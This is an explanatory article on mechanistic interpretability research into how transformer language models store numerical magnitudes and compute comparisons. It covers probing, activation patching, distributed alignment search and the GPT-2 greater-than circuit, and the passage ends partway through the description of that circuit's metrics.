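# How transformers compute comparisons, orderings and superlatives

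## The parts of a transformer and the experiments used on them

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. A transformer takes in a text and gives every possible next piece of text a score. A good continuation often depends on comparing quantities, such as which of two numbers is larger, who was born first, or which item on a list costs most. Transformers learn rules for these comparisons during training instead of being programmed with them, and the rules are encoded somewhere among millions or billions of numerical weights. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such rules by examining the internal workings of trained networks. Its case studies on comparison range from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model analysed in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight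 model from the Chinese company Alibaba analysed in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026).

### From tokens to logits

Take the prompt "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, the units that the model processes. These can be words, fragments of words or, for numbers in Qwen, single digits, so that "60" takes up two positions. (The "position of a number" below means its last token, where the whole number is first available.) The model turns each token into a vector, 3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5-7B, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Each of the model's 28 layers then adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update as

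new residual = old residual + attention output + MLP output

A layer's attention output is the sum of its attention heads' outputs. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to combine information from those positions into a single vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a head determines where to take information from separately from what to take and how to write the result. The MLP then takes the residual stream at one position, with the attention output already added, and passes it through a layer of neurons (18,944 per layer in this model). In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero,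 and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the prompt above, the token that begins "60" should have the highest logit.

Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP at the position of "10" can't read the vector at the position of "60", so a head must bring the two operands together before an MLP can compare them. Since heads take information only from the current and earlier positions, this can happen no earlier than the position of the second number. Hanna and colleagues found the same dependence in GPT-2, where the MLPs that favour later years rely on heads to fetch the starting year. Attention can also do some of the selection itself, since a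 head that gives larger numbers higher scores mostly copies the largest.

### Tasks that are easy to confuse

"Comparison" covers several tasks, and a mechanism that solves one of them may be useless for another.

| Task | Example | What a correct answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing with a larger number | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any ending above 32 |
| Choosing between two operands | "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" | One particular number from the prompt |
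| Testing a value against a limit | "Is $5.40 between $3.00 and $8.00?" | Yes or no |
| Finding the argmax of a list | "The maximum of 12, 437 and 5 is" | The position of the largest item, then its value |
| Sorting | "Put 12, 437 and 5 in ascending order" | The place of every item |
| Producing or understanding comparative words | "Ann is taller than Bo, and Cy is the tallest" | A property, a direction and a comparison set |

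The war sentence contains only one operand. The numbers to compare with it are possible next tokens, and dozens of them are correct, so a model could do well without a mechanism for comparing two written numbers. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which contain two operands but call for a truth value, so the model never has to retrieve either number. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* describes a price task with a lower bracket, an upper bracket and an amount, and notes that several different algorithms solve it perfectly, so correct answers alone cannot show which one a model uses.

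To make a comparison using a word such as "taller" or "tallest", a model has to identify the gradable property and its direction ("shorter" reverses "taller"). For a superlative, it also has to identify which items belong to the comparison set. But a model can also write "the tallest building in the city" without comparing any heights, because the phrase is common.

### Reading activations

Probing is the least intrusive method. A researcher collects activations from many prompts and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict some property from them. Hindupur and colleagues, for instance, used regression to predict the logarithm of each number from the residual stream at each layer and position. They also fitted probes at positions where the number could not yet have had an effect, as a baseline for the other scores. Work on magnitudes often uses partial least squares, a regression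 that picks out the few directions most closely related to the target. A good probe score means that the activations contain the information, though it may be there only as a by-product of other computation.

The logit lens needs no fitting. It multiplies an intermediate vector, or the output of one head or MLP, by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If an MLP's output gives high scores to exactly the years after 1732, that is a strong hint about the MLP's role, though Rai and colleagues warn that such evidence is correlational. The logit lens can also mislead in early layers, because the unembedding matrix was trained only on the final layer's vectors. In more than half of the early layers of the language model BLOOM, the top token is often just the input token.

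### Changing activations

Activation patching is the main experimental method in the field. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and save its internal activations. They then run it on the second, replace one activation with the saved one, and record how the output changes. The prompt that shows the behaviour is usually called "clean" and the altered one "corrupt". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Between (60, 10) and (3, 10), only the first number changes, so patching can reveal components that represent its size or the outcome of the comparison, but not those that represent that the question is about a maximum.

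To make results comparable, researchers put the effect on a scale:

patching score = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is usually a logit difference, the logit of one candidate answer minus that of another. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Increasing an answer's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

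Here is one patch by hand. The clean prompt has the numbers (60, 10), the corrupt prompt (3, 10), and the patch copies the part of the activation that encodes the first number's size. One would expect the patched model to answer 60. In Qwen it answers 3, as Hindupur and colleagues found: the patch makes the first number count as the larger one, and the model then gives whichever number stands first in the prompt it is actually processing. The logits to compare are therefore those of "3" and "10". This choice has a second advantage, since a patch that merely smuggled the value 60 into the run could not raise the logit of "3". With invented logits, and treating each number as one token:

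| Run | Numbers in the prompt | Logit of "3" | Logit of "10" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (60, 10) | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Corrupt | (3, 10) | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| Patched | (3, 10) | 11 | 15 | −4 |

The score is (−4 − (−12)) / (−2 − (−12)) = 8/10 = 0.8. The model's answer has not changed, because "10" still has the higher logit, even though the score is close to 1. Suppose a stronger patch gives "3" a logit of 17 and "10" a logit of 13. The difference is now 4, the answer changes to "3", and the score is 16/10 = 1.6. Scores above 1 are possible because "3" is not a sensible answer to the clean prompt, so the clean run is only a rough reference point. In yes-or-no tasks, the same two tokens are the right answers to the clean and corrupt prompts, so a score of 0 does mean "no effect" and a score of 1 means "fully restored".

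Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. If head A affects the answer, it may do so only through a later MLP, or it may do so directly while the MLP amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by sending A's altered output to one chosen receiver and leaving every other component's input from A unchanged.

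In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction to an activation and observes the output, without needing a second prompt. Bhardia and colleagues took the direction along which one head's output varied most across their prompts and added different amounts of it. The margin between "Yes" and "No" shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This shows that the direction can affect the answer, but it does not by itself show that the direction represents a magnitude, or even a comparison, since a direction that simply means "Yes" would have the same effect.

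### Searching for a variable

Patching a whole vector replaces everything in it, and patching single neurons assumes that each quantity has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how that assumption fails with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold mixtures of the inputs, h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. If h1 represented p, copying h1 from a run on p = 1, q = 1 into a run on p = 0, q = 1 would change the output to "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees makes its coordinates p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the other run and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes "true".

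Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher writes down a hypothesised algorithm with a variable, such as "the first number is larger", and picks a layer, a position and a number of dimensions. For many pairs of prompts, the researcher uses the algorithm to work out what the output for one prompt should be if the variable took its value from the other. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the model's weights frozen, so that swapping the chosen dimensions produces those outputs as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, and it should be measured on prompts not used for fitting. With only 16 fitting examples, Hindupur and colleagues got an IIA of 1.000 on those examples and 0.688 on new ones, so they increased the number of fitting examples to 128.

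A search this flexible can find structure that the model does not use. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance when the network was small but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful swap means. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, illustrates the dispute with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output normally depends only on the third unit. Yet patching along the diagonal between the first two units changes the output exactly as if x were stored there, because it pushes the second unit away from its usual zero. Critics call this an illusion. The developers of DAS replied that the critics' test would also rule out directions that a network clearly uses, because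 normal activations seldom line up neatly with the directions that later weights respond to. A DAS result is more convincing when researchers also find specific heads or neurons that write to the direction or read from it.

### Present, used, necessary

These methods support claims of different strength. Information is present if a probe can recover it. It is used if changing it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it.

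In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that probes can decode from it. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the nesting depth (a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth in the harder versions of the task), but deleting the directions that the probes had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it matches, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, against 0.014 for a random link. The deletion showed that the depth directions are not necessary, but further interventions suggested that the model does use them to help steer attention to the right bracket. These models are very small, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts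 in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where a concept's parent category was often readable from directions that had only weak control over the model's predictions.

In patching, copying clean activations into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Comparisons illustrate this because they need both operands. If the corrupt prompt corrupts both, restoring one may have no effect, even though corrupting either one would have been enough to break the answer.

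Tests of whether a component is necessary can understate or overstate its importance. Some models contain backup heads that become active when the usual head fails, so an important head can look dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros or an average, can also do damage merely because the replacement value never occurs in normal operation. For example, Rai and colleagues note that if a quantity's values lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where there are no actual values.

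*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for a whole circuit: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Hanna and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit for both sufficiency and necessity. Hindupur and colleagues say that much of their evidence on Qwen establishes sufficiency, and they do not claim that the model would fail without the parts they found.

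## How models store magnitudes

To compare two quantities, a model must first represent both in a form that reflects their size. The prompt "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" contains both numbers, but to answer "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" the model has to recall both birth years from training. Work on recalled facts like these contributed much to the idea that models represent quantities on an internal scale.

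### Remembered years, heights and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied six properties from the Wikidata database: birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked several models, chiefly Meta's open-weight Llama 2 family, questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They recorded each model's answer and saved the residual stream activations at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used the activations to predict the model's answer rather than the true value, so a prediction could be accurate even when the model's answer was wrong.

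In Llama 2 13B, each of these vectors has 5,120 entries. With only 1,000 examples, ordinary regression could fit any target perfectly, even a random one. A common remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most, but those may have more to do with a person's profession than with the year of birth. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the target from the start. For birth years it works like this:

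1. Subtract the average vector from every vector and the average year from every year.
2. For each of the 5,120 entries, compute the covariance with the years, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. Scaled to length one, these 5,120 covariances form the first direction.
3. Project each person's vector onto this direction. Each person now has a single score, and a simple regression converts scores into years.
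4. Remove from the vectors everything that the score accounts for, and return to step 2 to find the next direction.

After k rounds, with t for a person's scores and c for the regression coefficients, the prediction is

predicted year = average year + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₖtₖ

The usual measure of success is R², the share of variation in the answers that the prediction accounts for. Seven directions gave an R² of 0.91 for birth year. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties except elevation, where it was 0.43. Across the models, two to six directions generally accounted for 95% of what PLS could recover, whereas earlier work with PCA needed 50 to 100. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or used random vectors, PLS recovered nothing.

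### A monotonic representation, and a test of it

Heinzerling and Inui also gave the idea a formal definition. Write x for an entity's activation vector and take any two entities i and j, where i has the larger value. The property has a linear representation if there is one steering vector u such that

xᵢ − xⱼ = αᵢⱼu, with αᵢⱼ > 0

The representation is monotonic if, in addition, αₕⱼ > αᵢⱼ whenever h has a larger value than i and i has a larger value than j. For example, the step from Einstein (born 1879) to the actress Nina Foch (born 1924) must be longer than the step from Einstein to Popper (born 1902). The definition fixes the order of the values but not their spacing, so a difference of 20 years may correspond to a longer step in one century than in another.

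No real model could meet this definition exactly, because the vectors for Popper and Foch differ in many ways besides birth year. The experiment instead tests one consequence of the definition, that adding more of u to an entity's vector should steadily raise the model's answer. For each property, Heinzerling and Inui tested 100 entities that they had not used for fitting. They added u at 80 strengths, chosen to cover the range seen in the fitting data, in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. For each entity they computed the rank correlation between strength and answer, which is close to 1 if greater strengths consistently give larger answers.

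Llama 2 13B normally gives Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. Pushing its activations further along the first PLS direction changed the answer to 1929, 1932 and finally 1941. When they were pushed the other way, the answer changed to 1887 and 1882, then jumped to 1619 and ended at 1815. The first direction was the most closely related to birth year across people, but the fifth gave smoother control. Pushes along the fifth moved the answer from 1880 to 2012 with a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.91 for the first and 0.39 for the sixth.

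Edits changed the model's population answers in jumps. For Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, the unedited answer was 40,000. The smallest upward edit listed changed it to 10 million, the next few to 1.3 billion, and all larger ones to 7.5 billion. Downward edits gave 25,000 and eventually 12,000. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the plateaus come partly from numbers that are frequent in training text, since 1.3 and 7.5 billion have been the populations of China and the Earth. The rank correlation for Zittau was still 0.98, because that measure ignores the size of the jumps.

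The correlations, averaged over the test entities, were 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so no single direction can order all longitudes.

### Why elevation is hard to predict but easy to steer

Elevation had by far the worst fit of the six properties, but it was easier to steer than birth year. Heinzerling and Inui interpret the 0.88 for elevation as a sign of a highly monotonic representation, although elevation showed the least visible order in their plots of the two leading PLS directions.

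The two scores must differ partly because they measure different things. R² compares places with one another, and is high only if the vector for a mountain town lies further along the scale than the vector for a port, by about the right amount. The rank correlation is computed for one place at a time and measures only whether the model's answer rises as the push gets stronger, so answers of 360, 361 and 8,000 metres would give a correlation of 1. A direction that means "larger number" would therefore pass the steering test for elevation while carrying almost no information about which towns are high. Skewed data may also contribute, since a few very high places dominate the squared errors used to compute R². But populations are at least as skewed, and PLS predicted those well.

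A direction with a low fit can also steer a model well. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked with Llama 2 7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt ended in "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another person's and measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's decade. They compared ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and DAS, which learns a direction from the results of these swaps. The table converts each method's errors into shares of variance.

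| Direction from | Variance in birth years explained | Squared error after the swap, in decades² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 93% | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 75% | 7.1 |
| DAS | 31% | 6.4 |

Swaps along the direction that best predicted the years barely moved the model's output, and the error was 13.7 with or without them. That direction explained 93% of the variance, but some of this is overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues scored the predictions on the same people they fitted. With 4,096 weights for 8,000 people, ordinary regression would explain about half the variance even if the years were random.

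Their derivation shows where the bad direction comes from. If one rotates the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight that regression gives to each coordinate is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the coordinate + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the ridge penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose that one coordinate really encodes birth year and has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Its weight in ordinary regression is 0.5. Another coordinate is nearly constant, with a variance of 0.0001, and has nothing to do with birth year. In a sample of 8,000 people, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00011, so its weight is about 1.1, more than twice that of the real one. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best in Llama, the weights become 0.22 and 0.00009.

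As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which is how PLS builds its first direction. This helps explain why the PLS directions could steer the model. The DAS result shows that a direction can account for less than a third of the variation and still be the best one for changing the answer, so the same could be true for elevation. But Emneby and colleagues tested only birth years in Llama, so a generic "larger number" direction remains an equally good explanation for elevation, and the side effects of steering give it some support.

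### One scale or many

Heinzerling and Inui pushed the model's activations along the direction for one property and then asked about another. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others, so a push towards later birth years raised unrelated numbers almost as reliably as it raised birth years. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 against 0.58. (The 0.85 average has a reported spread of only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population, so these figures probably don't summarise the same measurements.) Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have one generic small-to-large range, which the context turns into years or metres, while the larger one combines such a range with directions specific to each property.

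Real-world correlations complicate this reading. People born later tend to die later, so the effect of birth-year pushes on death years, a correlation of 0.68, might even be desirable. Heinzerling and Inui also left open how a generic scale would convert between units, for instance whether a push that changes a date by 100 years would change a length by 100 metres or 1,000.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, read activations instead of changing them. They fitted a PLS probe on questions about one attribute and applied it to questions about another. On average, the probes did much worse on other attributes than on their own. If every quantity lay on one common scale, a probe for area should rank cities by population nearly as well as a population probe does. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation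 was 0.82 within an attribute and 0.25 across attributes, and in Qwen2.5-32B it was 0.77 and 0.21. The overlap varied widely between attributes, however, and was strong for the years in a person's life, where the probe for the start of a career predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

To control for real-world correlations between attributes, Takagi and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how well a probe predicts one attribute when the other is held constant. The overlap was uneven. In Llama, the population probe had a partial correlation above 0.7 with population and below 0.3 with area, while the area probe had one below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population. They attribute this to better-remembered attributes dominating the space they share with less familiar ones.

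The cross-attribute correlation of 0.25 is compatible with the 0.58 from steering. Each property can have its own direction in the activations, and steering along any of these directions can still shift later layers slightly towards larger numbers. If that shift is consistent, it can produce a high rank correlation even when it is small. The two studies also used different models, and both provide only average results, which don't show which later components read a common scale.

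Models also store numbers in the prompt in a partly shared, partly task-specific way. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about different tasks, such as "A number bigger than two is three", and extracted their activations from several models, including Qwen2.5-Math. The main directions of variation for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet the layout of the nine numbers relative to each other was nearly the same across tasks, and linear maps could largely convert one task's version into another's. Such maps are easier to find with only nine numbers, but the layouts matched far better than they did with the numbers shuffled.

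The same separation may occur on a larger scale in scientific papers, where numbers can be years, sizes or measurements. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits linear probes for magnitude that are almost perfect on artificial data but reach an R² of only 0.51 on text from papers, and suggests separate subspaces for different roles as a possible reason. Separate subspaces would matter for comparisons because a neuron that subtracts one magnitude from another needs both on the same scale. Two birth years probably already share a scale, but a number of apples and a page number may not. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use remembered scales to decide who was born first, and later experiments have tested this directly.

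### Four proposals for written numbers

For numbers that appear in the prompt, researchers have proposed four encodings.

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and fitted ridge probes at each layer to predict the numbers' values. The correlations between predicted and actual numbers were very high, and probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear ones. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so "linearly" in the title refers to a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps mean equal ratios.

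High correlations are also easy to get on this data. Assuming that numbers of each length are drawn evenly, a probe that used only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. The first-layer probes did roughly this, giving similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. Probes around layer 10 of Llama 2 7B were much more precise, but no layer's probe came within 1% of the true number more than half the time.

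Zhu and colleagues also added the probe's direction for the sum to activations in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral, which made the model output a larger sum in 73% of cases. When they patched the operands, however, each patch transferred only a single digit, even though a probe at the same position could read the value of the number up to that digit. In 5678 + 1234, for example, replacing the activation at the "7" with one from a run on 9999 gave 6932, which is the correct sum for 5698 + 1234.

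**Models store magnitudes on a compressed scale.** *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measures how the spacing between numbers changes as they grow. It takes groups of numbers close to powers of ten, reduces their activations to one dimension and fits a growth factor β to the gaps between successive groups. On a linear scale, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal, so β is 1. A β below 1 means the scale is even more compressed than a logarithmic one.

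| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

With PCA, the spacing of numbers in all three models looks logarithmic or even more compressed. With PLS it looks less compressed, and in Mistral the gaps even widen as the numbers grow, though with a standard deviation of 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because PLS was given the raw numbers as its target and so favours directions that reproduce their spacing. But PCA also has a weakness, because its leading direction held only 32% of the variance in GPT-2 Large and 60% in Llama 2, and in Llama 3.1 8B it barely put the numbers in order (a rank correlation of 0.41).

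Evidence from a different method also favours compression. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 with the distances that different scales predict. Logarithmic distances always fitted better than linear ones in the layers examined in Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Cacioli presents this as settling a dispute with Zhu and colleagues, but their probes also predicted logarithms, so the two results disagree less than this implies. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested rated the similarity of two years by their logarithmic distances from a reference point near the present, which squeezes distant centuries together. This suggests that the scale for calendar years may not start at zero.

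**Digit by digit.** Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the errors that models make. In long additions, Llama 3 8B was often wrong by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread a single digit. They then trained probes that place each digit t on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

From a single vector, probes for individual digits recovered all the digits of unseen numbers below 2,000 with an accuracy of 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe for the number as a whole was exactly right less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama's tokenizer gives every number up to 999 its own token, so the model never receives the digits of those numbers separately.

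To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325. On prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", the output was exactly right in 10 to 15% of cases and close in about half, while a linear edit achieved roughly 1% or less. Most of the model's behaviour therefore remains unexplained, and they say it may also hold redundant representations.

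**On a helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with several circles. In their formula, the vector for a number a is a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line and a single circle together form a helix. The circle with period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. In GPT-J, an older open-weight model, researchers replaced a number's activation with the fitted helix and measured how far this restored the logit of the correct sum. The helix raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect on addition.

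The tasks didn't include comparison. The closest was integer division by 5, which depends more on a number's rough size than on its last digit. On that task, the polynomial and the helix both scored 4.55, and PCA did better with 5.24. The helix also covers only numbers below 100. At 100, the main direction of variation in GPT-J's activations has a sharp break.

Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence for readable digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that every language model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe couldn't read the last digit from it at all. The probe could read the digit from the transformers, and almost perfectly from pretrained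 models of up to 671 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows that different model families also learn very similar arrangements of numbers in their input embeddings.

### What each encoding means for comparing 39 and 41

The choice of encoding matters for a pair like 39 and 41, because the numbers are close and the smaller one has the larger last digit.

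| Encoding | How 39 and 41 differ | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value | 2% of a scale from 0 to 99 | Any gap that is large for the scale | Small gaps, if the same scale also has to hold millions |
| Logarithmic | 1.1% of a scale from 1 to 99 | Small numbers, and numbers of different lengths | Large numbers with a ratio close to 1 |
| Digit circles | Tens digits 36° apart, last digits 72° apart | Telling whether two numbers are identical | Deciding which digit counts, and which of two digits is larger |
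| Helix | 2 steps along the line; 7.2° on the period-100 circle | Coarse size from the line, fine differences from the circles | Ignoring the circles that carry no order |

On either of the first two scales, a neuron can compare two numbers with one subtraction. It gives the position of one number a positive weight and that of the other a negative weight, and the sign of the result shows which is larger. Whether the spacing is even or logarithmic matters only when there is noise, because the spacing then determines which pairs the model gets wrong. On the logarithmic scale, 2 and 4 are 14 times as far apart as 39 and 41, although both pairs differ by 2.

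Comparing numbers stored as digits takes more steps. The model has to check which number has more digits, then compare the leading digits, and move on to the next place only if they are equal. Comparing only the last digits of 39 and 41 would give the wrong answer. If each digit is stored only as a position on a circle, even single digits are harder to compare, because 9 sits next to 0 and no straight axis through the circle puts all ten digits in order. The model would need a nonlinear step to compute that 4 is more than 3. But storing numbers as digits keeps large numbers precise, so 7,000,039 and 7,000,041 differ as clearly as 39 and 41 do.

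With a helix, a model could compare two numbers using either the line or the period-100 circle. On that circle, 41 is 7.2 degrees ahead of 39, so the model could infer that 41 is larger. This works only for gaps below 50. For example, 95 is 36 degrees behind 5, so the model would need the line to correct the comparison. The period-2 circle doesn't help with either pair, because all four numbers are odd.

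One activation vector can contain all of these representations at once, because it has thousands of dimensions and the proposals partly overlap. The helix includes a value line, its period-10 circle is the circle for the last digit, and its period-100 circle is a smooth version of the circle for the tens digit. A logarithmic curve is also almost straight over a short range. Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers in Qwen2.5-Math was nearly at right angles to the direction for magnitude (88.8 degrees), so a model can read either without disturbing the other.

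Models' behaviour also suggests that they mix numerical size with similarity between digit strings. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other, explained 21%. Together they explained 73%. Labelling the numbers as integers or as text changed the relative influence of the two distances but never eliminated either. This mixture can cause mistakes when a model has to choose the quantity closest to a target. For example, if the target is 331, 231 shares more digits with it than 357 does, but 357 is much closer.

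The relative weight of these encodings is less certain. Cacioli reports that logarithmic size accounts for 55 to 63% of the distances between activations and the number of digits for only 8 to 15%, and concludes that digit structure is secondary. But the number of digits doesn't capture which digits a number contains, and the test could hardly have detected a circular encoding of the last digit, because 16 of the 17 numbers above 9 that it used end in 0.

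How much of the geometry an encoding takes up is also a poor indicator of how much the model uses it. When Cacioli steered Llama along the magnitude direction in layer 5, the choice between two quantities shifted about four times as much as with random directions, though only by 2.8 percentage points. In layer 23, where the logarithmic order was clearest, the effect was hardly larger than with random directions, possibly because the model had already moved the information it needed to the end of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing Mistral's activations at the operands had a large effect before layer 14 and almost none after layer 20.

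Errors in comparisons suggest that which encoding matters depends on how the numbers are written. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in just one digit. The error rate was 6% when the last digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared the numbers' values or logarithms, it should almost never get pairs wrong that are hundreds apart, so this result favours a digit-by-digit comparison for numbers written in digits. Cacioli used expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", which can't be compared digit by digit, and found that accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% above the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Neither result rules out a magnitude scale for written numbers in other models, and Hindupur and colleagues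 changed Qwen2.5-7B's choice by patching directions that encode each number's size.

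## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small uses a number, all the way from a year in the prompt to the scores of the possible answers. The model has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so they could test every component in turn. Their standard example is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is correct.

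### The task and its two metrics

All prompts follow the template "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues used 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "siege", "romance" and "unemployment". The century XX ranges from 11 to 17, and the two-digit start year YY ranges from 02 to 98.

Most of these limits come from GPT-2's tokenizer, which gives frequent strings their own token and splits rarer ones. It splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model can complete such a year by predicting one token. But the tokenizer keeps 1700 and the years of the 20th century whole. Because "17" followed by "00" never occurs as a token sequence in normal text, training doesn't teach the model to predict it, whatever the model learns about numbers. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also didn't start any prompt from the lowest or highest remaining year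 of a century, so that every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid ending.

They measured performance in two ways. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to the ending y:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for all y > YY − sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

For 1732, the probability difference is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32, and the cutoff sharpness is p(33) − p(31). Both range from −1 to 1. Cutoff sharpness is included because a model that always answered "99" would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness for 1732 would be zero.

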